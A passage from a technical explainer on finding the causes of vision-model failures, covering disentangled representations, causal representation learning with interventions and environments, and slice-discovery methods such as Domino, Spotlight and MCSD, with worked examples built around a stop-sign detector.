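A suitable matrix is A = I − 2wwᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and w is a list of d numbers whose squares sum to 1. The proof sets the first number to √α and each of the others to √((1 − α)/(d − 1)), for any α between 0 and 0.5. The diagonal entries are then 1 − 2wᵢ² and the others are −2wᵢwⱼ, and none of them is zero. Every choice of α gives a different matrix, so there are infinitely many scrambled codes. With two factors and α of about 0.146, the matrix produces u and v from the example, apart from their order and a sign.

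The scrambled factors have the same joint distribution as the original ones, and a decoder that unscrambles them first produces the same distribution of images. A method that uses only images therefore can't distinguish the two sets of factors, and any code it learns must be entangled with respect to at least one of them. So no method can guarantee a disentangled code from unlabelled images without assumptions about how those images arise. The factors lack identifiability, which means that the data and assumptions don't determine them uniquely, even allowing for harmless changes such as reordering the coordinates.

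Despite the theorem, a method can still succeed on a particular collection of images if its inductive biases, the preferences built into its design, happen to suit the data. Stronger assumptions can also make the factors identifiable. For example, independent component analysis can recover factors that are not normally distributed if they combine linearly, whereas the theorem allows the decoder to be any function. Extra information, such as data from interventions, can also make the factors identifiable (see "Learning causal factors from interventions and environments"). The theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect it to extend to dependent ones.

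A search can still find the failures when the code is scrambled, because every image on which the detector fails still has a code, and the search can reach it by moving all the coordinates at once. But the engineer can no longer read the cause of a failure from a single coordinate.

### Choosing among trained codes

The theorem would matter little in practice if the inductive biases of existing methods suited ordinary image collections. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models on seven data sets, and their 2020 study expanded this to more than 14,000 models on eight. They combined six methods with six penalty strengths and trained each combination 50 times on each data set, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. They used simple images, such as drawn shapes, rendered cars and a robot arm, because scoring a code for disentanglement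 requires knowing the true factors.

One of their scores, the mutual information gap, compares the two coordinates that carry the most information about each factor. It measures how much more information the first carries than the second, as a share of the factor's total uncertainty. A code that stores brightness in a single coordinate scores well, while the mixed code from the example scores zero because u and v carry equal information about brightness.

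The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the other 41%. Runs with poor settings often beat runs with good ones because of the seed. The penalties made the coordinates sampled during training less correlated, as intended. But users normally take the encoder's mean values as the code, and for several methods these became more correlated as the penalty grew.

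Engineers could work around this by training many codes and keeping a good one, but identifying a good one seems to require labels. Measures that need no labels, such as how accurately the decoder redraws the images, had no consistent relation to disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues also tried selecting the method and penalty strength that scored well in one setting, then using them in another setting with a new random seed. The table shows how often this did at least as well as choosing at random.

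| Where the selected setting had scored best | Did at least as well as a random choice |
|---|---|
| Same data set, same score | 81.9% |
| Same data set, different score | 62.1% |
| Different data set, same score | 59.6% |
| Different data set, different score | 52.7% |

An engineer with unlabelled street photographs can only borrow settings from a different data set, which is only slightly better than guessing. Disentanglement scores can also rank the same models differently. Two of the trained models looked about equally disentangled, but the first had a mutual information gap of 0.66 and the second 0.33. On DCI, a score that is high when each coordinate helps to predict only one factor, the first scored 0.77 and the second 0.94.

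The study tested six methods, all from 2018 or earlier, on images much simpler than street scenes, so it doesn't rule out better results from later methods. The selection problem is harder to avoid, because anyone using a newer method would still have to identify its successful runs without labels.

### Factors that occur together

All of this assumed that the factors vary independently, but real ones often don't. Tall people tend to have longer feet, and photographs of snow may tend to be taken at dusk. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2021) showed that correlation makes the problem worse. Under the theorem, the right code fits the images as well as many wrong ones, but if the true factors are correlated and the VAE assumes independent coordinates, the right code fits worse than a wrong one.

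The reason is that a disentangled code with independent coordinates would generate every combination of factors, including very tall people with tiny feet. The training images contain hardly any such people, so generating them lowers the likelihood that the model assigns to the training data. In the two-factor example, if size s and brightness b have a correlation of ρ, they are no longer independent, but s + b and s − b still are. Dividing these by √(2 + 2ρ) and √(2 − 2ρ) gives two independent standard normals, so the VAE's assumption now holds for the mixed code but not for the correct one.

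Something similar happened when Träuble and colleagues trained 2,880 models without labels, most of them on images in which they had correlated one pair of factors. When an object's size and the viewing angle were strongly correlated, models typically used one coordinate for the direction in which both changed together and another for the small deviations from it. VAEs may lean towards such a code anyway. The researchers cite a 2019 result by Rolinek and colleagues that the standard design favours axes like those of principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variation.

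Their entanglement score for size and angle rose from 0.08 with no correlation to 0.38 with the strongest correlation, while the typical score for other pairs stayed at about 0.09. On two other data sets the rise was much smaller, from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20. Weak correlations did little harm. The usual disentanglement scores did not reveal the problem because they average over all factors.

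If snow and dusk occur together in the training photographs, the code is likely to mix them, and changing one coordinate then can't show which of them causes the model's errors.

### A few labels, or pairs of images

A few labelled images are enough to undo much of the entanglement. Träuble and colleagues used 100 of them to learn how to convert their trained models' two mixed coordinates back into size and angle. This reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17, and a hundred times as many labels reduced it only to 0.15. For factors with no natural order, such as colour, their linear conversion could fail, and a small neural network did better. However, someone has to know what the mixed factors are to label them, so this method can't discover unknown factors.

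Another approach trains on pairs of images that differ in one factor, without labels saying which factor it is. Training compares the codes of the two images coordinate by coordinate, treats the coordinates that differ least as shared, and gives them the same value in both codes. In the two-factor example, if two photographs differ only in brightness, the correct code changes in one coordinate and the mixed code changes in both. Training on pairs therefore favours the correct code, which training on single images could not do, however many there were.

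Träuble and colleagues trained 360 models this way, and many got a perfect DCI score even when the factors were strongly correlated. But they assembled their pairs from data sets in which every factor was known. Neighbouring video frames are a natural substitute, since most things stay the same from one frame to the next. For a road camera, they would give plenty of pairs that differ in the position of a car, but none that differ in season and few that differ in whether it is snowing.

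### New combinations and new values

The plan also depends on the code continuing to work on images unlike those it was trained on. To test a detector on bright snow when nearly all the training photographs show snow at dusk, the engineer needs the code's coordinates to keep their meaning for that new combination. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* that the theoretical guarantees for methods that use pairs apply only to the training distribution and to unlimited data.

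They tested generalisation directly by training more than 2,000 models to read the values of the factors from an image. The 17 approaches included VAEs, methods that use image pairs, ordinary supervised networks and networks pretrained on large photograph collections. Every test image contained something absent from the training images: a new combination of values (such as small squares, after training on small hearts and large squares), a value between the known ones, or a value beyond them.

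All the approaches performed poorly, especially on photographs of objects held by a robot arm, the most realistic images. When one factor took a value beyond the training range, the models tended to predict a value closer to that factor's training average, but they still predicted the other factors fairly accurately.

More disentangled codes generalised better. The correlation between the DCI score and accuracy on the new images was 0.63, although the correlation varied by data set and type of test. Schott and colleagues report that this agrees with *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi and colleagues, 2020), which also found a light correlation. When Schott and colleagues gave the final predictor a perfectly disentangled code, it generalised almost perfectly. But the methods designed to learn disentangled codes did worse overall than ordinary supervised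 networks.

These results are compatible, because a disentangled code would be very useful but existing methods don't learn one that stays disentangled on new images. The result with the perfect code is only mildly encouraging, since that code was correct on the test images by construction, and producing such a code is the difficult part. Learned codes do have some direct evidence in their favour. One of the models that Träuble and colleagues examined could redraw large objects at viewing angles where training had shown only small ones. Its code mixed size and angle, so a code can handle new combinations without being disentangled.

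### Natural images since 2025

Recent work tends to relax the original plan by adding some supervision or by no longer requiring each coordinate to capture exactly one factor. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) adds supervision by training a model on pairs of synthetic images with known factors, then transferring it to real microscope images without factor annotations. Using a pretrained network's features instead of raw pixels made classification of the real images significantly more accurate. The researchers claim this is the first application of disentangled representation learning to real-world data sets, which is true only under a narrow definition, given the earlier GAN studies on faces and traffic signs. The claim still suggests that such applications were rare as of 2025. The researchers chose microscopy partly because the number of factors is fairly limited,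 unlike in street scenes.

*Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues, 2025) presents DisCoVR, a method for a coarser separation that splits the code into a part shared across conditions, such as different patients or treatments, and a part specific to each condition. They criticise earlier methods for assuming kinds of independence that the process behind the data does not have, the same problem that arises when factors are correlated. DisCoVR's split could help show that a model depends on something that differs between two hospitals, but it would not identify the camera or the lighting as the cause.

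*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) describes the evidence linking disentanglement to generalisation as often "mixed or limited". It instead examines what must be true of a model's embeddings if the model handles new combinations of factors after training on only some of them. Its answer, given in the title, is that the embeddings must represent the factors linearly and in perpendicular directions.

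This is a weaker requirement than disentanglement in the sense used so far, because the directions don't have to line up with the coordinates. The mixed code of u and v already meets it, because brightness is the direction in which u rises and v falls by the same amount, and that direction is perpendicular to the one for size. A model could therefore generalise well with a code whose individual coordinates don't correspond to single factors, and an engineer would still need labelled examples, or some other clue, to find the brightness direction.

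## Learning causal factors from interventions and environments

The directions in a code that correspond to real factors can't be identified from unlabelled photographs alone. Causal representation learning tries to identify them from how images change when something in the world changes. It also drops the assumption that factors are independent, because one factor can cause another. For example, snow brightens a scene and clouds soften its shadows. The method aims to recover both the factors and the causal links between them.

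Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, give each factor a mechanism, a rule that computes it from its direct causes and some random noise:

zi = fi(direct causes of zi, noise)

The noise terms of different factors are independent, but the factors usually aren't. Most disentanglement methods assume independent factors, which is the special case where no factor causes another.

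### Few mechanisms change at once

Schölkopf and colleagues hypothesise that a small change in the distribution of the data usually alters only a few mechanisms, which they call a sparse mechanism shift. For example, temperature records from Austria and Switzerland differ because the weather stations are at different altitudes, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both countries.

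The stop-sign detector shows why the causal order matters. Suppose 80% of snowy photographs and 50% of other photographs are bright, and the detector moves from a place where 3% of photographs show snow to one where 30% do.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 3% | 30% |
| Bright, if there is snow | 80% | 80% |
| Bright, if there is no snow | 50% | 50% |
| Bright | 50.9% | 59% |
| Snow, if the photograph is bright | 4.7% | 40.7% |
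| Snow, if the photograph is dim | 1.2% | 14.6% |

The first three rows describe the photographs in causal order, from snow to brightness, and only one of them changes. The last three describe the same photographs in reverse order, and all of them change. Describing the photographs by their pixels is worse still, since a change in lighting can alter every pixel.

This would make failures easier to trace. If the detector loses accuracy after the move and only one mechanism has changed, the engineer has one possible cause to investigate instead of every difference between the two sets of photographs. *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (2024) presents a method that looks for the factors whose mechanisms changed, without first recovering the whole causal graph. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) argues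 that only the changed parts of a causal model need adapting after a shift, while a model without causal structure needs fine-tuning as a whole. An ordinary detector isn't divided into causal parts, so it can't be repaired one part at a time.

The hypothesis is only about what usually happens under small changes. A move from Arizona to Norway changes the snow, the daylight and the design of the road signs together, so the engineer again has several possible causes to consider.

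### What a second set of photographs adds

*Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) describes two ways to make factors identifiable: restrict the form of the model, or collect richer data from different environments. An environment is a setting with its own distribution of factors, such as a city or a dish of cells treated with a particular drug. Other methods use several views of the same scene or sequences of images over time.

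In the earlier example, unlabelled photographs could not distinguish sign size s and brightness b from the mixed code u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2. Suppose someone installs stronger street lights, which raise the mean of b by 2, and takes a second set of photographs. In the correct code, only the mean of b changes, whereas in the mixed code the mean of u rises by about 1.4 and the mean of v falls by the same amount. If the engineer knows that the new lights directly changed only one factor, they can rule out the mixed code.

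However, another wrong code is still possible, consisting of b and t = s + b. The lights raise b, and t rises with it, just as it would if brightness were a cause of t. To rule this code out, the engineer needs a third set of photographs, in which the signs are larger. The larger signs raise t without changing b, but t still depends on b. If the engineer knows that each intervention removes the influence of its target's causes, t can't be a real factor, because it would no longer depend on b.

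### One identifiability result in full

*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) turns this reasoning into a theorem that holds for any number of factors under four assumptions.

1. The image is x = f(z), where z is the list of factors and f is a smooth function that never produces the same image from two different lists.
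2. Each factor is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus normally distributed noise. In symbols, z = Az + D^(1/2)ε, where A contains the weights, D is a diagonal matrix of noise variances and ε is a list of independent standard normals. The causal links form no loops.
3. Each additional set of images comes from an intervention on a single factor. The intervention changes that factor's equation, adds no new causes and leaves the other equations alone.
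4. Every factor is the target of at least one intervention, so d factors require at least d additional sets.

The main theorem also requires perfect interventions, which remove the influence of the targeted factor's causes and can change the mean or variance of its noise. The engineer doesn't need to know which factor each intervention targeted, or have photographs of the same scene before and after it.

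Under these conditions, any two models that produce the same distributions of images have the same number of factors, the same causal graph, the same target for each intervention and the same factors, except for the factors' order and scale. For example, one coordinate might be three times the brightness and appear in any position, but it would not be brightness mixed with sign size.

Buchholz and colleagues also show what happens when an assumption fails. If interventions weaken or alter causal links without cutting them, we can learn only which factors are ancestors of which, and the factors stay mixed. If every intervention changes only the noise of a factor that has causes, any causal graph fits the data. The code with t = s + b is possible because of this kind of ambiguity. Fewer than d interventions aren't enough either. Interventions that fix a factor at one exact value, do(zi = v),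 also have to be excluded when f can be any nonlinear function. These interventions define a factor's effect on the loss, so data that would be ideal for testing a factor may be unsuitable for learning it.

Their algorithm learns the factors by training a network to tell ordinary images from images taken after an intervention. Street lights show why this works. If b has no causes and the lights raise its mean from 0 to 2, the log-odds that an image comes from the new set are

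−(b − 2)²/2 + b²/2 = 2b − 2

An ideal classifier must therefore compute the brightness, up to a scale factor and a constant, even though it receives only images. When the target has causes, they also appear in the log-odds, which lets the network learn the causal links. The researchers build the general form of the log-odds into the network's last layer.

They tested it on drawings of two, five or ten balls. The factors were the balls' coordinates, linked by a random causal graph. Their main score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), matches each learned coordinate with one true factor and averages the strengths of the correlations, so 1 is perfect. The method scored 0.87, 0.94 and 0.89, while a variational autoencoder scored between 0.19 and 0.31. These results required a lot of data, with half a million images for the five balls.

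### What an ordinary photo collection breaks

The groups available in a photo collection, such as city, month or camera, may be useful but seldom meet the theorem's conditions. January and July photographs differ in snow, daylight, foliage and clothing, so changing the month changes many factors at once. Each factor also still depends on its causes. Snow, for example, depends on temperature in every city and month. A perfect intervention on snow would have to set it regardless of temperature, which is easy in a renderer but very hard when photographing real streets.

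Each factor also needs its own intervention. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that the factors a method can recover depend on which shifts and interventions its data contain. For example, if every camera in a dataset is mounted at the same height, no method can learn from the images that camera height is a factor. If a detector fails at lower heights, users won't find out until someone mounts a camera lower.

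The assumptions about images and factors fail too. A parked truck that hides a stop sign also hides the sign's size, so different scenes can give the same photograph. Snow is often either present or absent, and the number of cars is a whole number, so neither follows a normal distribution. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) lists two more usual assumptions, that samples are independent and that the number of factors is known. Neighbouring video frames aren't independent, and nobody knows how many factors a street scene has.

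A method can still work when its assumptions are only roughly true, so it takes an experiment to tell how much these violations matter.

### A test in a light tunnel

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) ran such an experiment on real images with known factors. The apparatus is a long chamber with a lamp at one end, light sensors, and a camera behind two polarizing filters on rotating frames. It has five inputs: the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights, and the angles θ1 and θ2 of the filters. The filters scale the image's brightness by a factor proportional to cos²(θ1 − θ2) plus a small constant.

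This is far simpler than a street scene. A small neural network can imitate the images closely, and a network trained with labels can recover all five inputs from them, so the images contain the necessary information. The researchers tested one method from each of three families on the real data and on data from a noise-free simulator with the same inputs.

| Method | Extra information | Result on real data | Result on simulated data |
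|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, from Buchholz and colleagues | One intervention on each input | MCC of 0.285 | MCC of 0.891 |
| Multiview | Camera images paired with sensor readings | Found the colours but not the filter angles | About the same |
| CITRIS, for sequences | Which input was the target at each step | R² of 0.092 | R² of 0.120 |

The contrastive method received 60,000 images and interventions that closely followed its assumptions. It recovered the inputs fairly well on the simulated images but failed on the real ones, where five runs with different random starting points produced very different causal graphs.

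Gamella and colleagues blame noise in the process that turns inputs into images, which they suggest makes it hard for the method to detect the interventions. The lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, the camera adds its own noise, and the filter angles change the relative strength of the two. The theorem of Buchholz and colleagues extends to noise added to the image independently of the factors, but the tunnel's noise isn't of that kind, and the algorithm assumes no noise. The diagnosis is plausible, but the simulator replaced the whole imaging process, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of noise.

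Noise can't explain the other two failures, because those methods did no better without it. The multiview method looks for factors that two kinds of measurement share. It recovered the colours from the images and the light sensors, but not the filter angles, even when one of its views was an almost exact reading of the angle. The part of the network that processed images had not learned the angles. CITRIS learns from sequences and needs to know which factor each intervention targeted. The coordinates assigned to each input should have predicted that input with an R² near 1 (R² is the share of a factor's variation that a prediction explains).

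The researchers reproduced earlier synthetic experiments to check their set-up, tried many training settings and got help from developers of the contrastive and multiview methods. They still can't rule out that the multiview method and CITRIS would have worked with a different network design or more data.

Gamella and colleagues stress that success in the tunnel would not guarantee success elsewhere, although a method that fails on such a simple system will probably fail on harder ones. They also chose the inputs using causal models that suited the methods, so the test challenged only the assumptions about how factors produce images, not those about how factors cause one another.

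### Scores that mislead

Even high scores need careful interpretation. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the usual measures on codes they had constructed, so they knew which ones were correct. When the true factors were correlated, an entangled code could reach an MCC of 0.97.

For example, suppose the two coordinates are s + b/2 and b + s/2, where s is size and b is brightness, so each contains much of the wrong factor. If size and brightness are independent, the MCC is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. If their correlation is 0.9, the MCC rises to 0.99. So the contrastive method could have mixed the factors substantially and still scored 0.891 on the simulated tunnel images. The same is true of its scores on the balls. Its 0.285 on real images is still a clear failure, because a code that matched each factor would score 1 no matter how correlated the factors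 were.

Other measures have other faults. The disentanglement part of the DCI score can be perfect for a code that has lost nine of ten factors, which is a serious problem for anyone searching for unknown causes of failure. R² with a linear predictor is more reliable in several respects, but it can't tell a code with one factor per coordinate from a linear mixture. Random codes can also score well if they have many coordinates and the test set is small. Joshi and colleagues found that their MCC grows roughly as √(2 ln m / n) for m coordinates and n test images. With 1,000 coordinates and 100 images, that is about 0.37, higher than the contrastive method's score in the tunnel. (The tunnel has only five factors, so this doesn't explain the 0.285.)

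It isn't always clear how many factors a code should contain, either. A circuit with a resistor has four measurable quantities (temperature, resistance, current and voltage), but physical laws let only two of them vary independently. A code containing just temperature and current loses no information, yet existing scores can't distinguish it from one that has dropped two independent factors.

### Weaker assumptions, coarser answers

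Some recent theorems make weaker assumptions about the environments. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows environments that change several unknown factors at once and alter causal links without removing them, which is much closer to a comparison between cities. The full causal graph is still recoverable, but each factor may remain mixed with those of its direct causes that also directly affect everything the factor directly affects.

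If a factor affects no other factor, its coordinate can also contain all of its direct causes. For example, if snow affects brightness and brightness affects nothing else, the brightness coordinate can contain any amount of snow. A detector that is sensitive only to snow could then look sensitive to brightness. The theorem also requires many environments. With ten factors and fifteen pairs that remain dependent when all the other factors are held fixed, the first of its two conditions on environments requires 36 environments, and the second requires more.

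Acartürk and colleagues recover a block of factors together, which is a coarser result than recovering each factor. Each of their interventions can target several unknown factors, and the block contains every factor targeted by at least one intervention. The block must include the direct causes of each of its members, and the interventions must affect the block in enough different ways. Under these conditions, the code separates the block from everything else, but it doesn't separate the factors within the block from each other.

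They tested their approach on rendered images of a robot arm with six joints, keeping the lighting, camera positions and background fixed. In one version of the experiment, which met all the usual assumptions, they tried to recover each joint separately. They trained without labels, then used 1,000 labelled samples to convert the learned coordinates into angles. Typical errors ranged from 7 degrees for the best joint to 27 for the worst. A network trained on 5% of the labels was about as accurate on three joints and better on the other three. With all the labels, its errors fell to 2–6 degrees.

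The other version used continuous video in which other joints moved along with the intended one, which broke even the weaker assumptions. The block explained 55% to 63% of the variation in the joint angles, compared with 23% to 33% when training did not encourage the separation. This is progress towards ordinary video, but a block containing snow, cloud and brightness only narrows the search for the cause of a detector's failures. It does not show which of the three is responsible.

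### What counts as changing one factor

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) raises the more basic problem that, although a causal model predicts what an intervention will do, somebody has to decide which real actions count as that intervention.

Suppose a causal model predicts that snow brightens a street but does not affect traffic, and photographs taken after a snowfall show less traffic. A defender of the model can reply that the weather changed the traffic separately, so this wasn't an intervention on snow alone. This defense becomes circular if an action counts as an intervention on snow only when everything else behaves as the model predicts. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under this circular interpretation, every causal model that fits the ordinary data passes every test. To avoid this, researchers have to specify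 which actions count as which interventions without relying on the test results.

Coarse factors cause a related difficulty because they group together cases that can have different effects. In one of their examples, a figure stands on one of six spots, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the left-hand spots bring a reward and the third brings a penalty. Going left therefore brings a reward two thirds of the time if the figure picks a left-hand spot at random, but a penalty every time if it always picks the third. Similarly, a light dusting and a blizzard both count as snow, so the effect of "adding snow" on a detector depends on the mix of light and heavy snow.

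They conclude that there is no unique causal representation, and that identifying factors from the environments in the data doesn't guarantee correct predictions about other actions. The second conclusion probably matters more for finding a detector's weaknesses, because the detector may meet changes that the data never contained. The factors don't have to be unique, since an engineer can use any set that people understand and that correctly predicts the effects of the changes the detector will meet.

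### From factors to failures

Even a correct set of factors doesn't show which ones harm a particular model. These methods learn from the images and never run the detector, so they would recover the same factors for a detector that fails in snow and for one that doesn't. The recovered factors also have no names, so someone has to look at images to work out that one of them is, for example, brightness.

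The engineer then has to measure how the detector's loss depends on each factor. The contrastive method learns to infer factors from images but not to generate images, so the engineer can't use it to add snow to an image and run the detector again. The engineer can sort existing test images by their snow coordinate and compare the detector's performance, but dusk or some other confounder may distort the gap. The recovered causal graph can show what to hold constant. If time of day affects both the light and the chance of snow in the collection, the engineer should compare snowy and clear photographs taken at the same hour. A confounder missing from the graph would still distort this comparison. The section "Confirming that a factor causes the failure" covers such tests, including ways to divide a loss of accuracy among the mechanisms of a known graph.

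## Grouping a model's errors into slices

Slice discovery starts with the model's failures, whereas written lists, learned codes and causal methods start with factors and then test whether the model fails on them. An engineer runs the model on labelled images that it did not train on, converts each image into an embedding, and searches the embedding space for groups of similar images that the model often gets wrong. Anything the images in a group have in common is a candidate factor.

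### Hidden stratification

Some of the clearest evidence that such regions exist comes from medicine. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studied models that read X-rays. A label such as "abnormal" covers several kinds of case, and a model can do badly on one kind without much effect on its overall score. The paper calls this hidden stratification.

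Their most worrying example was a model that detects collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had one. The model did much better on these patients than on untreated ones, who are in more danger. The table gives this result and two others. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Sensitivity is the share of cases that the model detects.

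| Task | Measure | All cases | A subset with good results | A subset with poor results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 (chest drain) | 0.77 (no chest drain) |
| Abnormal bone or joint | AUC | 0.91 | 0.98 (surgical hardware) | 0.76 (degenerative disease) |
| Hip fracture | Sensitivity | 0.981 | 1.000 (moderately displaced) | 0.900 (subtle) |

(Only 38 of the hip fractures were subtle, so 0.900 means about four missed fractures.)

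For the bones and hips, a radiologist had labelled the subsets, much as one would test a written list of factors. A radiologist found the role of chest drains by looking through the model's mistakes and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then tried to automate this step with k-means, a standard method that divides points into k groups around k centres. They applied it to the model's embeddings and compared a group with many errors to a group with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, so a person comparing the two would probably have noticed the difference. The method failed on the bone X-rays, where hardware appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other.

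### Domino, step by step

K-means forms its groups without using the model's errors, so it can easily split a failing subset or merge it into a larger group. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, found that appending each image's loss to its embedding often fails to fix this, probably because the embedding's other numbers outweigh the loss. Their method, Domino, builds the errors into the clustering itself.

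1. CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, turns each image into an embedding. If the embedding is long, principal component analysis shortens it to 128 numbers.
2. Domino fits a mixture model, which treats the images as coming from 25 slices. Each slice has a share of the images, a bell-shaped cloud in the embedding space, a probability for each true label and a probability for each prediction.
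3. Domino keeps the slices whose predictions differ most from their labels.
4. It searches a large set of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches each slice (see "Naming what a group of errors shares").

The second step looks for the slices that maximise

sum over i of log [ sum over j of P(j) × P(zi | j) × P(yi | j)^γ × P(ŷi | j)^γ ]

where zi is the embedding of image i, yi its true label, ŷi the model's prediction and P(j) the share of slice j. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating which slices each image probably belongs to and re-estimating the slices from those memberships.

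The weight γ controls the balance between coherence and error. Suppose the detector misses a sign, and the prediction "no sign" has a probability of 0.9 in slice A but 0.05 in slice B. With γ at 1, the prediction favours A by a factor of 18. If both slices have the same spread, six coordinates in which the image sits at the centre of B and one standard deviation from the centre of A would cancel that factor. With γ at 10, the value that the researchers used, it would take 58 of the 128 coordinates. A large γ can therefore put images in the same slice because the model made the same mistake on them, even if they look quite different.

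Domino ranks slices by the sum of the absolute differences between their label and prediction probabilities. If 90% of a slice's images contain a stop sign and the detector reports one in 30%, the score is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, counting both "sign" and "no sign". But a slice made up equally of missed signs and false alarms would score zero, even though the detector is wrong about every image in it. Domino reduces this risk by starting each slice with images that nearly all share one type of error or correct answer.

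Domino outputs a short list of slices, each with a descriptive phrase and a membership probability for every image. An engineer would normally look at the most probable members first. Domino needs only predictions from the model, so it also works on a model whose internals the engineer can't inspect.

### Other ways to find the region

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, an earlier method designed to repair classifiers as well as diagnose them. GEORGE takes the classifier's own embeddings, compresses them to fewer dimensions with a program called UMAP, and clusters each class separately. It then trains a new classifier to do well on the cluster where it performs worst.

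On photographs of skin lesions, GEORGE separated the benign images that contained a coloured patch from those that did not. In 70% of runs, it also split the benign images without a patch. In one of the clusters this produced, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in any other cluster, though GEORGE had no information about biopsies. The classifier's AUC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 when the benign cases were limited to those that had needed a biopsy.

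Spotlight drops the idea of dividing up all the images. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search for one bad region at a time by giving each image a weight,

ki = max(1 − τ‖zi − μ‖², 0)

where μ is the centre of the region and a larger τ makes it narrower. The search adjusts both to maximise the weighted average loss, while keeping the total weight above a minimum so that the region can't shrink to a few terrible mistakes. To find another region, it discounts the losses of images that it has already covered.

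In a test on a classifier that predicted gender from portraits, the five regions contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. A region can also contain images from more than one class, which a GEORGE cluster can't. On ImageNet, Spotlight found a group of assorted tools and another of dogs, apparently because the classifier confused the classes within each group.

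*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) presents PlaneSpot, which uses few dimensions to make clustering easier. It reduces the classifier's embeddings for one class to two dimensions, then adds the classifier's weighted confidence in the correct class as a third. With only two other coordinates, the confidence is much less likely to be outweighed. PlaneSpot ranks its clusters by error rate times number of errors. A cluster of 300 images with 120 errors scores 48, and a cluster of ten images with ten errors scores 10, so large problems rank above tiny ones.

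*FACTS* (2023) focuses on spurious correlations. It first amplifies them, which should make images that break a correlation stand out more, and then forms slices. In one test where birds were correlated with grass, the method returned slices of birds in water and birds at sunset. It also returned a slice of birds in grass, but the model got all of those right, so an engineer could use the slice's accuracy to rule it out.

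### Slices without a fixed shape

Domino and PlaneSpot model a slice as a bell-shaped cloud, and Spotlight models it as a ball. Images that share a property may not form either shape. For example, snowy photographs could lie along a long, curved band from light flurries to blizzards. A ball around the whole band would include many photographs without snow, while a small one would cover only part of the band.

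*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) defines a slice's coherence by neighbours instead of by distance from a centre. Its method, MCSD, uses embeddings from a pretrained network to link each image to its k nearest neighbours. The manifold compactness of a slice is the number of links between its images divided by the number of images. With ten neighbours per image, a random 5% of the images would score about 0.5, whereas a slice that contained all its members' neighbours would score 10.

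MCSD gives each image a weight wi between 0 and 1 and maximises

sum over i of wi × li + λ × sum over i and j of wi × wj × qij

where li is the model's loss on image i. The weights may add up to at most αn, where n is the number of images and α is the largest share that the slice may take. An optimisation program finds the weights, and the αn images with the highest weights form the slice. To get another slice, the engineer removes these images and runs the method again.

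If λ is 0.5, an isolated mistake with a loss of 3 adds 3 to the total. A correctly classified image with a loss of 0.1 and eight links to the slice, counting both directions, adds 0.1 + 0.5 × 8 = 4.1, so MCSD selects it over the mistake. The slice can therefore include images that the model got right if they resemble the failures.

Yu and colleagues tested their measure on a large set of celebrity portraits, which they narrowed by hair colour and gender. Each narrowing should make the set more coherent. Compactness rose at every step, but the variance of the embeddings did not always fall. This supports the measure for obvious properties such as hair colour, though it is less clear that it works for subtler ones. Allowing a flexible shape also carries a risk, because a group of linked images could gradually change from snow to fog.

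MCSD uses the loss rather than the predicted class, so it applies to models other than classifiers. Yu and colleagues also ran it on an object detector for driving.

### Settings that change the answer

The choice of embedding can determine whether a failure is found at all, and the evidence on which embedding works best conflicts. In Domino's tests of trained classifiers on natural images, CLIP and BiT (a network pretrained on a very large photograph collection) worked about equally well, and both beat the classifier's own embeddings. Their advantage was much smaller for spurious correlations, presumably because a classifier that relies on a background has to represent it.

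Sohoni and colleagues found an even larger difference on a classifier for blond hair, which did badly on blond men. With the classifier's own embeddings, the best-matching cluster contained about 88% of the blond men, but only about 14% of its members were men. With BiT, the best-matching cluster contained 68% of the blond men, and about 93% of its members were men. But on their three other datasets, GEORGE did better with the classifier's own embeddings, so it seems sensible to try both kinds.

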